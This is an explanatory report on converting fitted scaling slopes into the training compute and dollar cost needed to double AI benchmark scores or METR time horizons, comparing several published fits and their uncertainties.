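# The compute needed to double AI benchmark scores, and what it would cost

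## What doubling a score means, and how a slope becomes a compute requirement

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Models trained with more computation, measured in arithmetic operations, tend to score higher. The relation is regular enough that analysts fit a line to it and extend the line to models that nobody has trained yet. They use the line to estimate how much more computation it would take to double a score, say from 30% to 60%, and then use a price per unit of computation to convert that into dollars. The answer depends heavily on which models were included and on the shape of the curve fitted to them. It also depends on what "double" means for a scale that stops at 100% or has no natural zero.

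Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it, not counting those used later to answer questions. Many developers do not publish this number, so analysts usually estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

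### Loss, scores and scale

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting vocabulary tables, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Loss followed a power law. It was proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.050 when compute was divided optimally between model size and data. At that exponent, a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. A power law makes a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, so analysts speak of its slope. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats any such line as a local empirical model, because slopes differ between experimental regimes.

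Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula for loss that includes a floor, the loss that even an ideal model would have because natural text is partly unpredictable. Only the loss above the floor shrinks with scale, so if the floor is more than half of a model's current loss, no amount of compute will halve that loss.

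"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" also found that the earlier recipe put too much compute into model size and too little into data. It tested this by comparing Chinchilla, a new model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The six-times rule puts both training runs between 5 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chinchilla still did better on a wide range of tests, and beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. So compute alone does not determine a model's score, and a line fitted to models from many developers mixes the effect of more compute with differences in how well each developer used it.

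Benchmark scores have a less simple relationship with compute than loss does. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures over five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall scores on two large collections of tasks rose along an S-curve, flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. When the researchers predicted larger models' scores from those of smaller models alone, the predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Scores on individual tasks were less regular, and predictions were poor where the available models had barely begun to score.

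### Three curves and the multiples they imply

To turn a line into a compute requirement, an analyst needs the slope and the equation it belongs to. The slope is how much the score, or a transformed version of it, rises with each tenfold increase in training compute. The calculation gives the compute multiple for a doubling, which is the factor by which compute must grow for the score to double. Three equations are in common use. The slopes in the examples below are invented.

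Suppose first that the score follows a power law, so that it is proportional to compute raised to the power b. Multiplying compute by M then multiplies the score by M^b, so doubling the score requires M = 2^(1/b), whatever the starting score. If b is 0.5, doubling the score takes four times as much compute.

A score may instead rise by a fixed number of points, b, for each tenfold increase in compute. Doubling a score of y means adding y more points, which takes y/b tenfold increases, or 10^(y/b) times as much compute. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, going from 20 to 40 takes two of them, or 100 times as much compute. Going from 40 to 80 takes four, or 10,000 times as much compute.

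The last equation accounts for the S-curve by replacing the score y with its log-odds, or logit, which is ln(y/(1 − y)). This stretches the two ends of the percentage scale and turns the S-curve into a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If log-odds rise by b for each tenfold increase in compute, doubling the score takes 10^((logit(2y) − logit(y))/b) times the compute. A score of 20% has log-odds of −1.39 and a score of 40% has −0.41, a gap of 0.98, so with a slope of 1 the doubling takes 10^0.98, or about 9.6, times the compute. Going from 40% to 80% at the same slope is a gap of 1.79 and takes about 62 times the compute.

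*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) wrote the relation this way, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted it to 809 models. The second paper uses natural logarithms for the odds and base-10 logarithms for compute. Anyone reusing a published slope has to check which logarithms it uses, because a slope per tenfold increase in compute is 2.3 times as large as the same slope expressed per unit of the natural logarithm of compute.

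| Score now | Doubled score | Power law, exponent 0.5 | Linear, 10 points per tenfold | Log-odds, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4× | 3.2× | 5.6× |
| 10% | 20% | 4× | 10× | 6.5× |
| 20% | 40% | 4× | 100× | 9.6× |
| 40% | 80% | 4× | 10,000× | 62× |
| 45% | 90% | 4× | about 32,000× | 250× |

The columns describe different data, so the sizes of their multiples can't be compared directly, but the way each multiple changes with the starting score can. The log-odds column levels off towards the top of the table because an S-curve is nearly a power law at very low scores. With a slope of 1, its multiple never drops below about 4.9. The linear column has no such lower limit, and its straight line would eventually pass 100%, so it can only describe the middle of an S-curve. A statement such as "doubling the score takes ten times the compute" is therefore incomplete for two of the three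 equations unless it gives the starting score.

All three formulas have the slope in the denominator of an exponent, so small changes in the slope can greatly change the compute multiple. Halving the slope squares the multiple. A log-odds slope of 0.5 instead of 1 raises a multiple of 9.6 to 92, and one of 62 to about 3,800. Even with a fairly tight slope estimate of 1 ± 0.2, going from 40% to 80% could take anywhere from 31 to 174 times the compute.

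The same algebra converts other kinds of improvement into compute. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that let a developer reach the same score with less training compute. If a better method raises log-odds by 0.5 at every level of compute and the slope is 1, it has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.5, or 3.2. Multiplying actual training compute by that factor gives the model's effective compute. Mertens and colleagues use this conversion to express differences between periods and between developers as compute factors. A score can also double without the extra FLOP if methods improve enough.

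### Scores that cannot double

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly cannot double its score, because the maximum is 100%. Under the log-odds formula, the compute multiple needed to double a score grows without limit as the starting score approaches 50%. At a slope of 1, the multiple is 250 from a starting score of 45% and about 8,500 from 49%. At 50%, the doubled score is 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so the formula gives no finite multiple.

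A model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that random guessing earns 25% on the usual four-option test. Analysts correct for this by subtracting the chance score and dividing by the rest of the scale: (raw − chance) / (1 − chance). On a four-option test, a raw 40% becomes 20% and a raw 55% becomes 40%, so moving from 40% to 55% doubles the corrected score. Doubling the raw score from 40% to 80% raises the corrected score from 20% to 73%. Either change could be called a doubling, but with a log-odds slope of 1 on corrected scores, the first takes 9.6 times the compute and the second 250 times. Mertens and colleagues apply this correction to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, before fitting anything.

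Some benchmarks also need rescaling at the top. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 43% for the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI therefore rescales those scores so that the best attainable result counts as 100%.

For models that already score well, an alternative to doubling the score is halving the errors. A model at 80% makes 20% errors, and halving them takes it to 90%. Because the log-odds curve is symmetric, this takes exactly as much compute as going from 10% to 20%, which is 6.5 times at a slope of 1. Going from 98% to 99% takes about 5 times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a related measure in a note on capability metrics, the number of nines of reliability. A success rate of 90% has one nine and 99% has two, with no upper limit, and each halving of error adds 0.3 nines. METR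 argues for this measure because going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. Any error-based measure is weak near a perfect score, where the remaining errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key.

Neither transformation helps once models are too weak or too strong for the benchmark. Ho and colleagues point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good ones both score 100%. Models now move quickly through the middle range, where scores are informative, so a single benchmark yields only a short section of the trend line. The time horizon and the capability index are attempts to build a scale that covers a wider range of ability.

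### Time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) replaced the percentage score with a length of time. A model's time horizon is how long a task can be, measured by the time it takes people, for the model to complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

The METR team assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script and takes a person three seconds; the longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the team took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length (for 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates). Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model the team fitted a curve of this form:

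probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is one half. The estimated horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

These figures measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work. A model with a given horizon does not necessarily have an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at about a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

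Doubling is better defined for time than for a percentage, because zero minutes is a real zero and there is no maximum. If the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with slope b, then doubling the horizon takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute at every level. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor also cancels, because a doubling is a ratio. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter than at 50%, but Kwa and colleagues found that both had doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, keeping the old estimates for the earliest models, the long-run doubling time did not change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human timings and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would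 move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. These doubling times are all measured over calendar time, during which compute and methods both improved, so they do not give a compute slope by themselves.

Errors that affect some models more than others do not cancel. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. Results become more sensitive to modelling choices as fewer tasks remain too hard for the models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI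 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Equal ratios of human time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI grows steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A power law fitted across that flat range would overstate how much the next doubling of compute extends the time horizon.

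### An index with an arbitrary zero

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from different benchmarks into one number per model, and currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version of the approach that Ho and colleagues set out. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), so a model's expected score is 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A statistical procedure finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the observed scores, without using training compute or release dates.

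The index gain needed to double a score on a single benchmark depends on the benchmark's steepness. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 per index point. By the formula, going from 40% to 80% takes about 22 index points on WeirdML and 8.5 on ARC-AGI. If each tenfold increase in compute added 10 index points (an invented figure), doubling the score would require about 170 times the compute on WeirdML and about 7 times on ARC-AGI.

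Doubling a model's number on the index itself has no fixed meaning, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all predicted scores unchanged. Multiplying them all by a constant also changes nothing if the steepness values are divided by the same constant. Epoch AI set the zero and the unit by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it calls absolute index values "meaningless by themselves". Doubling Sonnet's number on this scale means adding 130, which is six and a half times the distance from Sonnet to GPT-5. The original paper put zero at the difficulty of an older benchmark called WinoGrande, and on that scale the June 2024 version of Sonnet stood at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Doubling Sonnet's number there means adding 1.81, a little over twice the distance between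 the same two models. Any compute requirement for doubling the index would therefore depend on where the zero is placed.

Differences between scores stay the same if the index's zero point moves, so an analyst can use them to estimate compute. If a tenfold increase in compute adds b points, a gain of g points takes 10^(g/b) times the compute. Time horizons can give g a meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues found that the index predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for). When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points, so doubling the horizon takes about 10^(5/b) times the compute. That estimate comes from the models of late 2025 and may have become outdated. Ten points should mean as much at 110 as at 140, but this depends on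 the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shape.

### From a line to a budget

Whatever the scale, the analyst has to choose which models to include in the fit. A full-sample fit is a regression on every model whose score and compute are known, such as the 809 models that Mertens and colleagues used. A frontier fit uses only models that were among the best or largest when they came out. A within-family fit uses models of different sizes that one developer built with the same method, such as the versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Ruan and colleagues found that within such families, a general capability score drawn from several benchmarks rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. They also found that families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

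The slope of the chosen fit determines how many times more compute a doubling requires. Multiplying an existing model's training compute by that number gives the size of the run that would double its score, and multiplying that size by a price per FLOP gives the cost. The final step compares this cost with what developers and the wider industry spend on research and development. The fitted lines use only the compute of the final training run, which produces the released model. A developer's research compute also includes experiments, synthetic data and failed runs, so a budget that could pay for the final run may still be too small to cover the work leading up to it.

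## Estimates from all models with known training compute

The largest fit of this kind uses data that Mertens and colleagues assembled on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the AI platform Hugging Face tested downloadable models under the same settings. The researchers added 87 proprietary and large open models from TIGER Labs, the group behind MMLU-Pro, although developers had reported some of those scores themselves. Neither source recorded how much text each model was trained on, so the researchers collected token counts by hand, mainly from model pages and release papers, and applied the six-times rule to calculate training compute.

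The 809 models come from far fewer than 809 separate training runs, because people often take a released model, train it a little further and upload the result under a new name. The study gives each derivative the token count of its base model, and 211 base models account for 770 of the leaderboard's entries. Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten developers that the study treats as major, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Most of the rest are small, so a fit to the full sample describes small models better than frontier models.

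### The slope and what it implies

The regression has this form:

log-odds of score = constant + slope × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The models are divided into three periods, each of nine months to a year. The period effect is how much better models from a later period do, on average, than models from the first period at equal compute. The developer effect is a company's average advantage over small developers, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title. The remainder covers everything particular to one model. With period and developer held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the MMLU-Pro score by 0.79. This is close to the figure needed for a budget calculation, because it comes from comparing models of different sizes that were built with roughly the same methods available.

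The multiples below come from putting the slope found by Mertens and colleagues into the log-odds formula, and the paper does not report them. Raising a score from 20% to 40% takes about 17 times the compute, and raising it from 40% to 80% takes about 185 times. For a model already at 80%, halving the error rate from 20% to 10% takes about 11 times the compute.

Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. At this slope, doubling its score to 60.4% with Meta's 2023 methods would have taken about 40 times as much compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at that scale a year later, but its methods had also changed.

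These percentages are corrected for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions offer up to ten answers, a corrected score of 20% corresponds to a raw score of 28%. Doubling the raw score from 20% to 40% triples the corrected score, from 11% to 33%, and takes about 57 times the compute instead of 17.

The statistical uncertainty is much larger than any of this. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.41 to 1.17. Across that interval, the compute multiple for going from 20% to 40% ranges from 7 to about 240, and the multiple for going from 40% to 80% ranges from 34 to about 22,000. The interval is wide despite the large sample because the standard error accounts for similarities among models from the same developer, and there are few developers.

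Dropping the period and developer effects makes compute look more productive. Mertens and colleagues also fitted a plain logistic curve to the raw scores. Its slope is about 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute, assuming the published formula uses the natural logarithm of compute in units of 10^18 FLOP, which puts the curve's midpoint where the data are. On that curve, going from 20% to 40% takes about 9 times the compute, and going from 40% to 80% takes about 59 times. Newer models tended to have both more compute and better methods, and the plain curve's estimate of the effect of compute includes all of the improvement.

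The period effects can be converted into compute in the same way. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than equally large models from the first, which is equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. Almost all of that gain came between the first and second periods, since the second period's effect was already 0.70. The researchers also tested whether the same increase in compute raised scores more in later periods. The slope was 0.64 in the first period and 0.80 in the last, a difference well within the margin of error. If the difference is real, going from 20% to 40% took 34 times the compute in the first period and 17 times in the last.

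### Narrower samples from the same data

Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on the 122 models from major developers, then split those models at the median compute into two groups of 61. The slopes come from their appendix, and the multiples are calculated from the slopes with the same formula as before.

| Sample | Models | Slope (standard error) | 20% to 40% | 40% to 80% | Error halved, 80% to 90% |
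|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 17× | 185× | 11× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 (0.142) | 13× | 106× | 8× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 (0.240) | 8× | 43× | 5.5× |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 (0.116) | 126× | 6,900× | 55× |

Splitting the models by size changes the estimate far more than limiting them to those of major developers, which changes it only modestly. Doubling a score from 40% to 80% takes 43 times the compute at the slope of the smaller models and 6,900 times at the slope of the larger ones, a 160-fold difference within one dataset. The two slopes differ by more than twice their combined standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, a narrower range of compute can change a slope for reasons unrelated to how much added compute improves scores.

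Compute figures are least reliable for the larger models, which someone planning a very large training run would naturally look at. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose models are all in the larger half, do not publish parameter or token counts. For 16 models with undisclosed counts, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they describe these estimates as subject to substantial uncertainty.

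The low slope also makes better methods appear to be worth more compute, because when extra compute raises the score less, more of it is needed to match the same improvement in methods. Among the larger models, the last period's advantage over the first was 0.80 in log-odds, only slightly more than the 0.69 in the full sample. Dividing each advantage by its slope gives a 51-fold gain in effective compute for the larger models, where the slope was 0.467, and a 7.5-fold gain for the full sample, where it was 0.789.

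### Compute's share of frontier performance

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. They took the best-scoring model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. For each one, they added up the contributions of compute, period, developer and the model itself to its log-odds. Compute contributed 77% of the total for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

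This share depends on the starting point from which compute is counted. The published coefficients give 77% and 88% only if counting starts at 10^18 FLOP. The same regression gives 52% and 81% if it starts at 10^22 FLOP, and 93% and 95% if it starts at a single FLOP. None of these starting points is more correct than the others, so the 80 to 90% figure is not a fixed property of frontier models.

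The difference between the two models avoids this problem because the starting point cancels. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher than Llama 2 70B's. On these figures, extra compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The model-specific remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 made poorer use of its compute by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B did by Meta's. (The parts add up to 2.6 because of rounding.)

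These results depend on an estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of the time, for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7 to 32 times less than the figure in the regression. With the slope unchanged, compute would then have contributed between 1.7 and 2.2 of the 2.5 points of log-odds, which is most of the gain rather than all of it, and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient.

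Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis on 793 models, without the LifeArchitect.ai figures. The best model of the last period was then DeepSeek V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5 to its lead over Llama 2. The accompanying table is inconsistent, since its parts add up to 1.2, its stated total is 2.5 and the two scores imply 1.8. But dividing 1.5 by the 1.9 tenfold increases in compute between the two models again gives a slope of about 0.8. The guessed LifeArchitect.ai figures therefore do not seem to have much effect on the full-sample slope, although they could matter a great deal for the sample of 61 large models.

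Compute explains much less of the differences among models in general. It accounts for 32% of the variation in log-odds across all 809 models, and 45% among those from major developers. These numbers come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. In the full sample, about 47% of the variation remains specific to individual models. If the estimates are right, frontier models used several thousand times more compute than the early leaders, a gap large enough to outweigh most other differences. Two ordinary models usually have much more similar amounts of compute, so other factors mostly explain why one scores higher.

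### How much models differ at equal compute

The model-specific part is large even within one company. Mertens and colleagues took models from the ten major developers, removed each developer's average and the effect of the release period, and pooled what remained. Models at the 90th percentile of this remainder used their compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The gap is about 1.27 in log-odds, which is more than the increase needed to double a score from 20% to 40%. If two models share a developer, release period and compute budget, and the one at the 10th percentile scores 20%, the one at the 90th scores about 47%.

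Not all of this gap reflects skill at training. A model fine-tuned for another purpose may do badly on MMLU-Pro, and the remainder also includes any error in the compute estimates. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap between the same percentiles was 186-fold, which may partly reflect deliberate training for mathematics.

Differences between developers are of a similar size. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. The six-times rule leaves out compute used for teacher models or synthetic training data, so a developer that relied on them can look more efficient than it was.

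Efficiency gains have quickly lowered the compute needed for a modest score. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to reach a corrected 15% was Google's Flan UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the sample, Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached the same score with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. Developers' own techniques and progress shared across the field contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. The estimate that doubling a score takes 17 times the compute therefore applies to a developer that changes nothing except the size of its training run.

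### A full-sample fit on a capability index

Ho and colleagues ran a similar regression with their capability index in place of a single benchmark. Across all models with compute estimates, the index rose by 0.22 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24), or about 0.51 for each tenfold increase in compute. In their conversion to METR's time horizon, the horizon doubles with each 0.19 rise in the index. Doubling the horizon would therefore take about 2.3 times the compute, with a range of 2.2 to 2.7 from the uncertainty in the slope.

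This estimate is probably too low. Ho and colleagues warn that their all-model slope is biased upward, for the same reason as the plain curve through the MMLU-Pro scores. They prefer a slope of 0.168, from models that share one training recipe. The multiple of 2.3 is far smaller than the MMLU-Pro multiples mainly because doubling a time horizon is a much smaller step than doubling a middling benchmark score.

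### Straight lines through GPQA and MATH scores

The simplest estimates leave scores as percentages. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots Epoch AI's test results against training compute for two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing, and some scored lower because of errors with the answer format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by around 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. MATH Level 5 consists of 1,324 of the hardest problems from a larger collection of competition mathematics (Epoch AI, *MATH Level 5*). Scores on it rose by around 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, with much more scatter.

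On the MATH line, doubling a score from 20% to 40% takes 15 times the compute, and doubling it from 40% to 80% takes about 225 times. Correcting GPQA scores for guessing turns a gain of 12 raw points into 16 corrected points. Doubling a corrected GPQA score from 20% to 40% (raw 40% to 55%) takes about 18 times the compute, and doubling it from 40% to 80% takes about 316 times. Doubling the raw GPQA score from 40% to 80% would take about 2,150 times.

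These results are surprisingly close to those from the MMLU-Pro regression in the middle of the scale, given that the tests, models and equations all differ, but the two sets diverge towards the top. All the multiples in this table are conversions of the published slopes.

| Change in corrected score | MATH Level 5, straight line | GPQA Diamond, straight line | MMLU-Pro, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
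| 20% to 40% | 15× | 18× | 17× |
| 40% to 80% | 225× | 316× | 185× |
| 80% to 90% | 3.9× | 4.2× | 11× |
| 90% to 95% | 2.0× | 2.1× | 9× |
| 95% to 99% | 1.7× | 1.8× | about 120× |

A straight line assumes that each further point takes the same multiple of compute, so it probably understates the compute needed for the last few points. With 15 times more compute, a model scoring 80% on MATH would reach 100% according to the straight line, but 91% according to the log-odds curve. The log-odds curve is more believable near 100%, but it may still understate the compute needed if a benchmark's last few questions are unusually hard.

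Neither line had much data in that region. In an early version of Epoch AI's table, no model with a compute estimate scored above 51% on GPQA Diamond or 58% on MATH Level 5. Denain also notes that the trends omit many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, for lack of compute estimates.

Scores in the table also depended only loosely on compute. GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, got 33% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-V2 got 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. On MATH Level 5, Qwen2.5-72B got 58% and Llama 3.1 405B got 45%, although the Llama model used about five times as much compute. Denain attributes the advantage of newer models at equal compute to algorithmic progress. Unlike Mertens and colleagues, he did not adjust the slopes for release date, so the 12 and 17 points probably include some of that progress.

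Some of the compute values are rough as well. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a 90% interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. For Mistral Large, it started from a press report that training had cost under 20 million euros and divided by an assumed price per chip-hour. Pricing a future run from an estimate like this is partly circular, because the estimate was itself based on a cost.

### Models since the fits

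These fits largely describe models that answer without much reasoning first. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because the data did not include the compute used for those steps. When they included these models, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

Reasoning models have since largely solved all three benchmarks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". The testing company Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and the best result in its *GPQA Diamond* (2026) is 95.45%, or nine of the 198 questions wrong. On MATH 500, a related set easier than Level 5, the top score was already 96.4% in January, according to Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. None of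 these scores can double, and halving the remaining errors on GPQA Diamond would mean getting four or five more questions right.

The newer results also test the old GPQA line. Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching the 85.6% that Vals AI measured for OpenAI's GPT-5 would take about 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP, some fifty times the upper estimate for GPT-4.5 based on Epoch AI's figures. Yet GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, so the line overstated the training compute needed for this score by a factor of at least fifty. That fits with developers' later statements that recent gains had come mainly from algorithms, but GPT-5 also uses compute to reason each time it answers, which training FLOP don't include.

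## Estimates from frontier models only, and why they differ

Because small models dominate the full samples, someone budgeting a very large training run might reasonably want to fit the line to frontier models alone. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a clear test of this because it draws one line through a whole dataset and another through a few leading models in it. The post plots 50% time horizons from METR against training compute from Epoch AI on logarithmic axes.

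Across all the models with both figures, the horizon rose in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.694, with an R² of 0.73. Ten times the compute corresponded to about 5 times the horizon, so doubling the horizon took 2.7 times the compute. A line through four of OpenAI's GPT models had an exponent of only 0.509, so ten times the compute corresponded to 3.2 times the horizon, and a doubling took 3.9 times the compute.

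The two estimates are close for a single doubling, but the gap widens over many. Ten doublings would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of about half a working year, and would require about 22,000 times the compute on the all-model line and 820,000 times on the GPT line.

Four points are too few to settle which line is better. A 95% confidence interval from four points extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the slope, against about 2 in a large sample. Even if the GPT line accounted for 95% of the variation, the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.86, which corresponds to between about 90 and 2.2 times the compute per doubling, and would include the all-model exponent. The four models were probably GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which a commenter on the post named. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of its estimates, lowered the horizon of GPT-4's first version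 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. GPT-4 had the most compute of the four, so its lower horizon would flatten the line and raise the compute needed per doubling.

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* extended the all-model line to tasks that would take a person 100 years, and estimated that they would require 10^35 FLOP. It used 10^31 FLOP as an optimistic ceiling for a single run, enough for tasks of about two and a half months, and concluded that the longer tasks were out of reach without a breakthrough in software or hardware. But the line already includes years of ordinary improvement in software. The paper acknowledged this, pointing out that Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 and had a much longer horizon. In the same data, horizons followed release dates more closely than they followed compute.

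### A paired estimate in dollars

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* also compares a full sample with a frontier sample, and then estimates a price. The comparison is in its empirical appendix, which supplies numbers for a model of economic growth. The full sample has 131 AI models from 2020 to 2025. The frontier sample has 56 models from 2024 and 2025, each with at least 10^23 FLOP of training compute and results on at least two benchmarks. The researchers averaged each model's scores on tests that Epoch AI runs, including GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems). They fitted a power law between the average score and compute, then repeated the fit with each model's best score.

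| Sample and score | Exponent (standard error) | R² | Compute to double the score | Cost, if a run now costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, average score | 0.064 (0.021) | 0.047 | 50,535× | $5.1 trillion |
| Frontier, average score | 0.159 (0.030) | 0.144 | 78× | $7.8 billion |
| Full, best score | 0.095 (0.017) | 0.117 | about 1,470× | $147 billion |
| Frontier, best score | 0.182 (0.024) | 0.233 | 45× | $4.5 billion |

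The appendix gives the multiples of 50,535 and 78 and the $7.8 billion figure. The other multiples and prices follow from its exponents and its assumed cost of $100 million per run. The frontier sample makes a doubling look far cheaper here, whereas the GPT line made it look more expensive.

Because the exponents are so small, slight changes in them greatly change the compute multiples. The 95% interval for the frontier exponent corresponds to between 24 and about 1,000 times the compute, at a cost of $2.4 billion to $100 billion. For the full sample, the range is about 740 to 12 trillion times. Dropping the top 5% of performers changes the full-sample multiple to 86,000, and dropping the bottom 5% changes it to 23,000.

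The calculation also has problems that a confidence interval does not cover. The average score was 52% in the full sample and 67% in the frontier sample, so a typical model in either could not double its score without exceeding 100%. The models also took different tests, three each on average in the full sample, so their averages are not comparable. For example, a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ranks fifth with 76.0%, ahead of GPT-4.5 with 73.7%. If developers and testers tend to give the strongest models the hardest tests, those models' averages fall and the line flattens.

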